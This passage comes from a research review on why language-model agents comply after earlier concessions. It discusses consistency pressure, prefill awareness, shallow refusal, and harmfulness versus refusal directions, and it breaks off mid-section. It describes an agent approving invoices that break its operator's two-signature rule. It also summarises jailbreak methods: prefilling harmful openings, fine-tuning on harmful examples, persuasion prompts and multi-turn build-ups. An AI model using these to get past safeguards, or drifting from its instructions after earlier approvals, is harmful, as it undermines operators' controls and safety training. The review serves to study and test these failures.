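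That half would count against a learned rule, but a persona could still explain it, because the agent's own approvals reveal more about its character than a colleague's do. Predictable approvals can help separate the persona explanation from consistency pressure. Approvals that the agent would nearly always give are weak evidence about its character, but consistency pressure does not weaken, because a later refusal contradicts a predictable approval just as much as a surprising one. Consistency pressure is therefore a natural candidate to explain the jump after one exchange in Meincke and colleagues' commitment condition. For the same reason, it is easy to fit to any large effect, so it needs evidence of its own.

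### Where the pressure could come from

The model may have learned to keep to its earlier behaviour from human writing. People in novels, letters and forum threads often defend what they have said and keep their promises, and a model that predicts such text well has to predict this behaviour too. Meincke and colleagues favour this explanation, and *Beyond Sycophancy* also describes the tendency as inherited from people. Neither traced it to any training data.

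Psychologists have studied people's tendency to stay consistent with their past actions for decades. In a standard experiment, people write an essay for a position they oppose, and their own views then shift towards it, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Cognitive dissonance theory attributes the shift to discomfort at having acted against their views. Self-perception theory holds instead that people infer their views from what they have done. Applied to a language model, self-perception theory would amount to the persona explanation.

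Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the experiment on GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to set the essay aside and rate him. In some conversations they offered the model a choice of essay but added that one kind would be more useful. In others they assigned the essay. On a standardised scale, ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 points when the essay was assigned and by 2.32 when the model had an apparent choice.

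About three quarters of the gap therefore appeared even when the model had no choice, and ordinary carry-over from a glowing or hostile text could explain that part. Neither carry-over nor the quality of the essays, as rated by a second model, explains why choice widened the gap. The result suggests that GPT-4o reproduces a human pattern, but it covers only one model and one politician.

The other possible source is training that rewards coherent conversation. There appears to be no experiment that varies this reward and measures the effect on consistency. The nearest evidence concerns a precondition, which is that a model can tell its own text from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of each next-token prediction,

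H = −Σ p log p

which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy when it read its own replies than when it read four other models' replies to the same 20 prompts. The gap was largest when the text stood in the assistant's turn. The base version, which had not yet had any chat training, showed almost no gap.

In OLMo-3-32B, the gap appeared with supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. Preference optimisation extended it to the same text in a user's turn or with no chat format. So chat training can give a model something like a sense of which text is its own, although the gap was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that familiarity may explain part of it, since a model's own text is predictable to it. Low entropy shows only that the model is confident about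 the next token, not that it is more inclined to agree with what it has said.

### Keeping a visible answer

The best evidence that ownership matters comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked for a final answer in a second turn. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the rest the letters "xx" replaced it. The second turn also reported advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. This advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

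On average across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the answer thus raised the log-odds of keeping it by about 1.16. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Its confidence in its first answer was also higher when that answer was visible, though showing it added no information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

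Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without reading the question again. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was still reading the question. To test whether the bias arose because text in the transcript outweighs knowledge stored in the weights, they invented cities and put all the latitudes into the prompt, so that both the answer and the facts were in the transcript. The bias was about as large as before.

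In the most important control, Gemma was told that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It changed that answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model that favors any visible answer should have shown the bias here too. Consistency pressure, unlike a simple learned pattern, predicts that the bias would disappear in this control.

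However, Gemma may have treated its own answer differently because of an error of inference rather than a drive to be consistent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that produced it. If so, Gemma counts the same evidence twice, once from the question and again from its answer. Gemma was also asked the same question twice, whereas the procurement agent faces a new invoice.

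The bias was strong, but Gemma still changed its answer 39.2% of the time when the advice contradicted a visible answer, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. It also overreacted to contradiction, and with its answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required. If the procurement agent resembles Gemma, one objection from an auditor might remove much of the pressure from the morning's approvals.

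### Crediting the answer to someone else

In Gemma's case, the visible answer was one it had really given. *Beyond Sycophancy* used answers that the models had never given and would not have preferred. It presented 78 moral dilemmas to eight models, each with a seven-point scale running from one option to the other. After recording a model's favourite point, it repeated the dilemma with a claim that someone had previously chosen one of the other six. It counted the model as committed if the planted point became more probable than the original favourite. These are the commitment rates for the three models with the largest effects:

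| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the other five models, most of them newer, the gap between the first and last columns was only 5 to 27 percentage points, smallest in GPT-5.4 and largest in Qwen-3.7-Max. Whatever causes the effect, developers seem to have reduced it, perhaps unintentionally, while training models to resist pressure from users.

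A follow-up on 20 dilemmas varied the wording of the claim. GPT-4o adopted the planted point 80.6% of the time when asked to note "your" previous answer, but only 13.3% when the prompt omitted "your". With "your" but no request to take note, the rate was 24.2%, and with neither it was 10.8%. Across the four models tested, "your" made a significant difference and the request to take note did not. Falsely telling a model that it gave an answer can therefore be enough to make it adopt that answer. The model may still infer that it must have had good reasons, so this result does not isolate a drive to be consistent either.

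The study also tested whether models kept the planted point after an argument for their original favourite. Seven of the models did so in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. GPT-4o kept about 24% of its commitments, regardless of whether the prompt had credited the point to the model, the user or another AI. This seems to count against consistency pressure, which should make a model defend its own positions most firmly, but the comparison includes only cases in which the model had already adopted the point. GPT-4o adopted few points from another AI, and those may have been the easiest for it to accept. This selection could hide a real difference in how firmly it holds its own positions.

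### One forced yes or no

Consistency pressure should also carry over from one question to another. Armstrong tested this with 120 subjects, from chess to politicians, and six yes/no questions about each. A conversation might ask whether chess is a sport, place "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn, and then ask whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions differed in exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. Armstrong calls the difference the coupling:

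κ = log-odds(second answer is Yes | first was Yes) − log-odds(second answer is Yes | first was No)

If a model classifies chess as physically demanding 60% of the time after a first answer of "Yes" and 40% of the time after "No", the coupling is 0.81. A positive value means that the first answer makes a matching second answer more likely.

Across 3,600 pairs of questions in 22 open models, the one token changed the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except Qwen3-0.6B, where the change was 71 points. To find the cause, Armstrong subtracted the activations at the answer token after "No" from those after "Yes", which gave a direction for each question. The more alike two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 on subjects held back for testing.

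Averaging these directions over questions gave each model a single shared direction g. Armstrong then fixed the component of the activations h along g at its average value m in ordinary text:

h ← h − (h·g − m) g

Removing this direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left most or all of it. The result resembles Arditi and colleagues' finding of a single refusal direction, but this direction may represent something simpler than commitment. It comes from the difference between "Yes" and "No", and removing it also changed how some models answered questions asked on their own. Leaving the first token of the text untouched avoided most of the damage to general ability, but three small Qwen models still kept the same answer to only 60% to 78% of single questions. In those models at least, the direction seems to include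 a general readiness to say yes.

The most awkward result for consistency pressure concerns the sign of the coupling. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling. In other words, saying "Yes" usually made the next "Yes" less likely. Armstrong also pushed activations a fixed distance along g and counted the questions whose answers moved the opposite way. Three of the models had matching base versions:

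| Model | Pairs with positive coupling, base → tuned | Questions that moved the opposite way, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |

A negative coupling can be consistent. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit has good reason not to call it a vegetable, and someone who thinks politicians are honest may be less inclined to call them overpaid. Instruction tuning may therefore have made some answers more coherent, but this is unlikely to explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base as Qwen3-4B. In that model, 96% of questions moved the opposite way and only 12% of pairs had positive coupling, even though many of the pairs, such as whether most lawyers are honest and whether most are trustworthy, clearly call for the same answer.

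These results are evidence against the idea that chat training creates the pull towards agreement, because the base models already had it and tuning made it less uniform. Asvin G. and Lindsey, who studied different models, also found that base models showed almost no recognition of their own text. So when one yes leads to another in a base model, the model is probably continuing a pattern in the text rather than treating the first yes as its own.

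The system prompt also made a large difference. In the main experiment, it instructed the models to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey. When it instead described Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as a helpful assistant, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. Tests of the procurement agent for consistency pressure should therefore keep its real system prompt, because a simplified one could reverse the result.

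### Text placed in the assistant's turn

An experiment on ownership needs some acts that the model treats as its own and some that it doesn't. This is hard to arrange because text in the assistant's turn looks the same whoever wrote it. If the model treats everything in that turn as its own, approvals inserted by the experimenter work as well as real ones, but the experimenter can remove ownership only by moving or relabelling the text. If the model sometimes treats inserted text as foreign, a weak effect may mean only that it didn't treat the inserted approvals as its own.

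Models differ in how much the position of a text matters. Some have no internal marker of authorship, which suggests that position can matter very little, and the label-swapping experiment by Anil and colleagues suggests the same.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that ownership can matter a good deal. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it, and the difference was largest when they had actually produced it. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. Of these results, this one is closest to a decision about refusal, because it concerns how risky an action seems. The small effect of telling the model is hard to reconcile with the large effect of the word "your" on GPT-4o's moral judgements. Neither a label nor a position in the transcript reliably creates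 ownership in every task.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models notice planted text. They first found trivial preferences, such as independent games over blockbusters, that a model expressed consistently across seven rewordings. In one condition, they planted an earlier assistant turn arguing for the opposite choice and then asked for a final answer. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and, separately, whether it said someone else had written the planted text.

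The two measures often gave different results. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still claimed the planted turn as its own when asked. In another 4%, it disowned the turn but kept to the planted choice. Across all the models and conditions, the correlation between detecting planted text and resisting it was only 0.08. A foreign writing style mainly affected detection, while a foreign preference mainly affected resistance. A tester therefore can't find out just by asking the procurement agent whether it is treating planted approvals as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey reached a compatible conclusion by examining the internals of Llama-3.1-70B, where explicit reports of planted text relied on a different mechanism from the change in entropy.

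Models also claim or disown text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful software tasks than failed ones. Hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident also changed how often Claude Opus 4.5 disowned messages. Models almost never remarked on a replaced turn when they were only asked to continue the conversation, so the lack of a remark does not show that a model took the planted turn as its own.

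For the procurement agent, the safest test material is approvals that it wrote itself and the tester saved. The tester can place them in the agent's own turns in one version and quote them word for word in the user's message as another agent's log in the other. Moving the approvals also makes them look less like the reply the agent has to write, which could weaken a learned pattern and confound the comparison. The layout of the replies offers a partial check. If the agent copies the layout equally often from either place but copies the approvals only from its own turns, ownership of the approvals is the more likely cause.

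### From opinions to refusals

None of these experiments measured refusal, so applying them to the procurement agent is an inference. The experiments with latitude questions and moral dilemmas varied who had given the first answer but then repeated the same question, while Armstrong asked a different question but did not vary who had answered the first. A test of the agent's case would need to do both, since the large invoice is a new request and this explanation requires the earlier approvals to matter because they are the agent's own.

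A trained refusal may also resist consistency pressure better than an opinion does. Safety training works directly against harmful replies, while nothing in training forbids a model to prefer one latitude or one side of a dilemma. Gemma changed its answers less often when it was more confident in them, and a model that is nearly certain to refuse may be just as hard to move. The procurement agent's rule is weaker than a trained refusal because it comes from the system prompt, and the agent already breaks it 20% of the time with no earlier turns. Consistency pressure is therefore a more plausible explanation for the invoice than for a plainly harmful request.

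Models can respond differently even on similar kinds of judgement. In another part of *Beyond Sycophancy*, models moved readily towards moral positions close to their own and much less towards distant ones, but this pattern did not appear on factual questions. Most of the newer models also showed only a narrow gap between self and other, which is a further reason not to assume that a current agent behaves like GPT-4o.

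It is also unclear what consistency would require of the agent. Approving the large invoice is consistent with approving the small ones, but so is refusing it because a large sum needs more care. The agent's instructions also favour refusal. The theory predicts more approvals only if the agent treats the four invoices as the same kind of decision, and Armstrong's negative couplings show that a model may contrast two related questions instead.

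Earlier refusals provide a cleaner test, because refusing the small invoices and then the large one is consistent under almost any interpretation. In several models, compliance was lower after a refused request. Jordan interprets this as consistency, though a learned rule of refusing would produce the same result. To distinguish the two explanations, the tester can plant three refusals of the small invoices, first as the agent's own and then under another agent's name. Approvals of the large invoice should drop by about the same amount both times if the model is following a learned rule, but should drop more when the refusals are the agent's own if the cause is consistency pressure.

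## Whether refusal depends on how a reply begins

Learned rules, personas and consistency pressure could each explain why the morning's approvals influence the procurement agent's decision about the large invoice. Shallow refusal concerns what happens after the agent starts to reply. If safety training mainly changed how replies begin, a reply that begins with "Approved" continues much as it would have without that training.

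Qi and colleagues set out the idea in a paper released in June 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their evidence and most later evidence concern single replies. It is less clear whether the idea also explains an effect that carries over from one turn to the next, because the model begins a new reply each turn.

### Measuring the depth of refusal

To find out where training had changed a model, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer from another model, and gave both versions the same answer one token at a time. At each position k they measured how far apart the two versions' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

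D(k) = Σ p_chat(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) · log [ p_chat(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) ]

Here x is the instruction, h is the harmful answer, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. Suppose the chat version gives a probability of 99% to words that begin a refusal at the first position, and the base version gives them 20%. If we treat all other words as one group, the divergence is 1.54. If the figures at the twentieth position are 5% and 3%, the divergence there is 0.006.

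In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. The chat models had learned to avoid starting such an answer, but once it had begun, they predicted its next words almost as the base models did.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with one of two refusal phrases. A model evidently needs safety training to begin a refusal but not to continue one. Qi and colleagues started the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with similar phrases. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model.

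Conversely, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, compared with 0% when it generated its own opening. Forty tokens raised the rate only to 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the increase. But 43% of replies were still not harmful after forty tokens, so refusal in this early model did not depend entirely on how the reply began.

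A fine-tuning experiment also provides causal evidence that refusal depends on how a reply begins. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model close to its original predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

Opening phrases may also cause unwanted refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the replies used in safety training into a refusal statement and the reason given for it, and found that the statement contributed significantly to refusals of harmless requests. We would expect this if training ties refusal to a stock phrase.

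### Why training might stop at the opening

Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores into probabilities p. Training can change the probabilities only by changing the scores.
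2. The matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ records how strongly each probability responds to each score. If one token already has a probability above 1 − ε, then ‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σpᵢ² < 2ε.
3. Let C be an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights. The gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than C√(2ε).
4. A training step therefore barely changes the later tokens. They remain nearly certain, so the same reasoning applies to the next step, and it continues to apply as long as the weights do not move too far in total.

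At ε = 0.01, where the model is 99% sure of the next token, the limit on the gradient is 0.14C. At ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which adds no information. Because 1 − Σpᵢ² is below 1 for any set of probabilities, the gradient is already below C at every position in every reply, including the first, however unsure the model is.

The measured probabilities are much closer to the second case, since the two Llama base models gave the later tokens average probabilities of around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but the bound still constrains almost nothing in practice.

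The supervised fine-tuning loss pushes up the score of each token in the example with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is 0.99 for an opening word with a probability of 1%, and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. It is 0.5 for a later token at the measured average probability, and a refusal has far more later tokens than opening ones, so training gets a good deal of signal after the opening.

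However, the later tokens of an example refusal teach a model how to continue refusing. Example replies rarely show how to abandon a harmful reply, so supervised fine-tuning would not teach this even if every gradient were large. This explanation is simpler, does not depend on near-certainty, and probably accounts for more of the pattern.

Preference optimisation does use harmful replies, but it can achieve its aim at the opening. The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

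P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training that pushes the first factor close to zero makes the whole reply improbable, even if the model would still be certain to complete it after h₁. The training signal then fades for the later tokens too. Direct preference optimisation multiplies every token's gradient by σ(−βk), where k is the bracketed difference in the loss given earlier, which is how much training has raised the refusal's log-probability minus how much it has raised the harmful reply's. The multiplier starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when βk reaches 3. A large enough change at the opening can cause this drop on its own.

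Other explanations start from different properties of training. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training gradient concentrates on the positions that decide whether a reply is harmful and vanishes beyond them. If that is the reason, the opening matters only because it usually determines whether the reply is harmful, and training would reach the last line of a reply whose harmfulness depended on that line. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive more signal because they influence every later prediction. The data may also contribute. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, which is not the study that introduced shallow refusal, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features distinguishing a preferred reply often lie in its early tokens.

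None of these explanations makes shallowness inevitable. A different training schedule in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text at positions 20 to 100. A reply can also go wrong after its opening, since Lyu and colleagues found that a model can switch from refusing to complying partway through.

### A new turn inside a harmful reply

If refusal is tied to the start of a reply, starting a new assistant turn partway through should bring it back. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this in 2025 by putting the beginning of a long harmful reply in the assistant's turn, inserting the marker that opens an assistant turn, and checking whether the model then refused.

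Without the marker, 25 tokens of a harmful reply cut refusals from almost 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of the time without the marker and 79.2% to 93.6% of the time with it, across four sets of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens without the marker, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens.

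With the marker, Gemma was responding to harmful content and not only to the interruption. When the researchers ran the same check while Gemma answered harmless questions from seven standard benchmarks, the check led it to refuse in at most 0.6% of cases on any benchmark. On harmless questions that merely look dangerous, it refused in 6.2% of cases.

Gemma's internal activity in one example fits this reading. Features linked to refusal were nearly inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the tokens of the inserted marker. The tool that identified those features came from the base version of Gemma, so the match with the chat version is imperfect. The method also worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, because a marker can only trigger refusal behavior that the model has already learned.

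These results support the central claim of shallow refusal, that refusal depends on the position in the reply. They also show that the claim is easy to overstate, because a model that has written 500 tokens of a harmful reply can still refuse. It rarely does so in the middle of a turn, but a few tokens of formatting are often enough to make it refuse.

### What should happen at the next turn

When the employee submits the large invoice, the software inserts the same kind of marker. The agent's three approvals are in finished replies, and a new reply is about to begin. If refusal depended only on how a reply opens, the agent should refuse the large invoice as often as it would with no approvals in the transcript. Earlier compliance should therefore have no effect across turns if refusal is purely shallow.

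The experiment with the inserted marker comes close to testing this prediction. In Gemma's format, the inserted text closes the assistant's turn and opens another, so the transcript contains a finished turn of harmful compliance followed by a new turn. On AdvBench, one of the four sets of requests, Gemma's refusal rate returned to 90.8%, roughly nine points below its usual rate. The earlier compliance may explain the gap, or the check may have missed refusals that began after the 20 tokens it examined. Unlike in a normal conversation, the user has made no new request and the assistant has two turns in a row. The consecutive turns are unusual enough that they might themselves cause the model to change course.

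Refusal often does not recover so fully in real conversations. Meincke and colleagues put their test request in a new turn, so the models began a new reply, yet compliance rose from 47% to 83% after one earlier concession. Shallow refusal can explain that rise only if the earlier turn affects how the next reply begins.

The missing step is easier to see in symbols. Let T be the transcript, including the new request, and let o be the opening of the agent's reply:

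P(approves | T) = Σ P(o | T) · P(approves | T, o)

The shallow refusal theory concerns the second factor, but earlier turns must have their effect through the first. The theory can therefore explain why a small change in the opening has large consequences, but not why the three approvals would cause that change.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, argue that a conversation can develop until a compliant opening is the natural way to begin a reply, and that refusal is then lost before the model has written anything harmful. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether earlier turns made compliant openings more probable. Their conversations also spread a harmful aim over several turns so that each message looked innocent, which could lower refusal for reasons unrelated to earlier compliance.

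One experiment tested whether the start of a reply determines the rest. Researchers had models write a short assessment and a decision to comply or refuse before each reply, then replaced that text in the last turn of 104 harmful conversations. When the inserted decision was to refuse, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave a safe reply every time, even before any training in this format. When it was to comply, the untrained versions gave far fewer safe replies, but the drop was much smaller in the trained versions. The early text of a reply therefore controls what follows, but how strongly depends on training.

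### Testing whether the agent's refusal is shallow

Before testing how earlier approvals affect the opening of a reply, a tester should find out whether the procurement agent's refusals depend on the opening at all. The tester submits the large invoice with no earlier requests in the session, tells the agent to begin every reply with the invoice number and the amount, and compares the approval rate with the usual 20%. If refusal depends on the first few words, replacing them with neutral ones should make the agent approve much more often. If the rate stays near 20%, the agent can refuse after a neutral opening, and shallow refusal is a poor explanation for anything that happens later in the session.

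There is reason to expect the second result. The evidence for shallow refusal comes from harmful requests that safety training teaches models to decline, whereas the two-signature rule comes from the system prompt. The agent has to read and apply the rule each time, and training has not linked the rule to a fixed phrase. Many agents also submit decisions through a form with fixed fields, where approvals and rejections begin with the same words, so a refusal cannot depend on how the reply begins.

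When an agent reasons in writing before it replies, its first words are the start of its reasoning, so a neutral phrase at the top of the visible reply might come after it has decided whether to refuse. The tester should apply the instruction to the reasoning where the software allows it.

### Copied openings

If the neutral start does raise approvals, the simplest explanation for how earlier replies affect a later one is that the agent copies their opening. Its three earlier replies all open with "Approved", so it opens the fourth the same way and then goes on to approve the invoice. The tester can check this by varying both where the verdict appears in the planted replies (at the start, as "Approved", or at the end, after a description of the invoice) and whether the small invoices lacked a signature or were correctly signed.

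| Planted replies to the small invoices | If the agent copies the opening | If it learns to approve single-signature invoices |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved" first, one signature | Approvals rise | Approvals rise |
| "Approved" first, two signatures | Approvals rise | No change |
| Verdict last, one signature | No change | Approvals rise |
| Verdict last, two signatures | No change | No change |

The two explanations predict different results in the second and third rows. A lax persona should give the same results as the learned rule in this table, because correctly signed invoices are not evidence of laxity, wherever the verdict appears. A broad rule of approving everything would raise approvals in all four rows.

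Copying is unlikely to be the whole cause in every model, because Dai and Patel found that models can copy an opening phrase without complying.

### Openings that shift without copying

The history might also change the opening indirectly. An agent that has learned a rule or inferred that its character is lax may begin in a more accommodating tone, whatever words its earlier replies used. The rule or the persona would then be the cause, and shallow refusal would explain how it lowers refusal.

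The tester can measure how much of the effect passes through the opening by sorting replies by their first words. Openings that do not state the verdict work best, since "Approved" at the start of a reply is itself the decision. The following figures are invented, but they match the agent's earlier approval rates of 31% when the user only lists the small invoices and 50% after planted approvals.

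| How the reply opens | Share of replies, listed only | Approves after this opening | Share of replies, planted approvals | Approves after this opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to help | 30% | 70% | 55% | 74% |
| Raises a concern | 50% | 8% | 25% | 12% |
| Neutral | 20% | 30% | 20% | 32% |

If the planted approvals had changed only how often the agent used each opening, the approval rate would have risen from 31% to 46.5%. The change in openings therefore accounts for 15.5 points of the 19-point rise. The other 3.5 points come from the agent approving slightly more often after the same opening.

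These figures alone do not show that the opening causes the approval, because the agent's decision may be set before it writes its first word. To test this, the tester can take the version where the user only lists the small invoices and begin every reply for the agent with an offer to help. An approval rate near 70% would mean that the opening causes the approval, while a rate near 31% would mean that it only reflects a decision already made. If a hosted model does not let users start its replies, the tester can instead instruct the agent to open with a given phrase, but this is a weaker test because the instruction itself might make the agent more likely to approve.

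### When no new turn begins

An effect that seems to cross turns may occur within one. Some software may let an agent take several actions in a row within a single assistant turn. If the agent processes all four invoices this way, its approvals of the small ones are in the same reply as its decision on the large one, and shallow refusal applies without any extra assumption.

To check, the tester can read the exact text the model received and look for the marker between the last small approval and the large invoice. If the marker is missing, the tester can insert it and run the request again. If approvals then fall back towards the cold rate, that would suggest the model had been approving the large invoice as a continuation of the same reply. If they stay at 50%, the break between turns makes little difference, and the cause must be something that persists across turns.

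Finally, the marker may be present but have less effect than it should. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) argues that models base their safety decisions too heavily on information gathered in the fixed template between the user's request and the reply. The activations at the template's tokens can depend on everything before them, including the agent's earlier approvals, so a compliant history could weaken the signal to refuse before the agent starts writing. A tester with access to the agent's activations can check this by comparing the strength of the refusal direction at those tokens with and without the approvals.

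## Whether the model still recognises the request as harmful

After approving three invoices with one signature each, the procurement agent may no longer recognise the missing signature on the large invoice as a breach, and so have no reason to refuse. Or it may recognise the breach as clearly as before and approve the invoice anyway. Each of the four explanations fits one of these possibilities better than the other, but none establishes which one occurs.

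If the agent refuses only when it registers the breach, then for a transcript T

P(refuses | T) = P(registers the breach | T) × P(refuses | registers the breach, T)

Suppose that when the user only lists the small invoices, the agent registers the breach 75% of the time and refuses in 92% of those cases. It then refuses 69% of the time overall, which matches the earlier approval rate of 31%. Planted approvals lower the refusal rate to 50%. This could happen because the agent registers the breach only 54% of the time, or because it refuses in only 67% of the cases where it does, with the other rate unchanged. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the approval rate, so they examine the model's activations. "Recognising" harm here means only that the activations contain a signal from which someone can tell that the request is harmful.

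### One signal for harm and another for refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's instruction are missing. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

When a model wrongly accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the instruction's last token were close to those for harmful instructions it refused, but its activations at the end of the prompt were close to those for harmless instructions it accepted. The activations at the first position therefore reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the second reflect whether the model is about to accept it. Subtracting average activations at the first position, as for the refusal direction, gives a harmfulness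 direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For a harmless request, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction evidently promotes words of refusal, even when they mean that the request is harmless.

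A commenter on the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work at this shallow level. The evidence for the harmfulness direction also varies between models. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the test, steering along that direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect disappeared once the test included a random direction of matched strength.

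Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 apparently represented most of these requests as harmful but complied anyway. The same may be true of the commitment effect that Meincke and colleagues found, but Zhao and colleagues tested single prompts, and an earlier concession might act differently.

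### Opposite results from long conversations

Two studies applied this kind of measurement to conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, and their results seem to conflict. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's harmful reply looked more benign as turns accumulated. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that harmfulness became easier to detect late in the conversation.

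| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and a version hardened against attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B |
| Conversations | Five, written by hand | Automated, using three methods |
| Requests | Five harmful aims | 100 matched pairs for fitting, 50 harmful and 50 harmless aims for testing |
| Tokens read | The model's final reply | The end of the user's message |
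| Main signal fitted to | Single requests with their replies | The last turns of conversations |

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of single-turn replies, where it identified harmful tokens with over 99% accuracy. They then took the final harmful reply from each conversation and, keeping its words the same, varied how many of the preceding turns the model could read. The classifier tended to label a smaller share of the reply's tokens harmful as the history grew, usually with a sharp drop once the model could read one earlier turn.

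They also tested which part of the history mattered. Moving the whole conversation into one user message gave almost identical results, which counts against consistency pressure as the explanation, since the model's earlier replies no longer appeared as its own. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies made that final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others. In those others, the user's messages were probably the main reason the final reply looked less harmful.

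Husieva and Alvarez used AUROC to measure how well a direction separated harmful from harmless conversations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation improved from early to late turns, most clearly in the middle and later layers, and was generally best when the model could read the full history.

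The harmfulness directions were also only weakly aligned with the direction that Husieva and Alvarez call refusal. That direction compares conversations that ended in a harmful answer with conversations that didn't, based on a score for the last reply. A conversation can end without a harmful answer even if the model never refused, for example because it misunderstood. The result therefore shows that recognising harm is loosely connected to avoiding a harmful outcome, but it doesn't isolate the link to refusal.

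### How far the differences resolve the conflict

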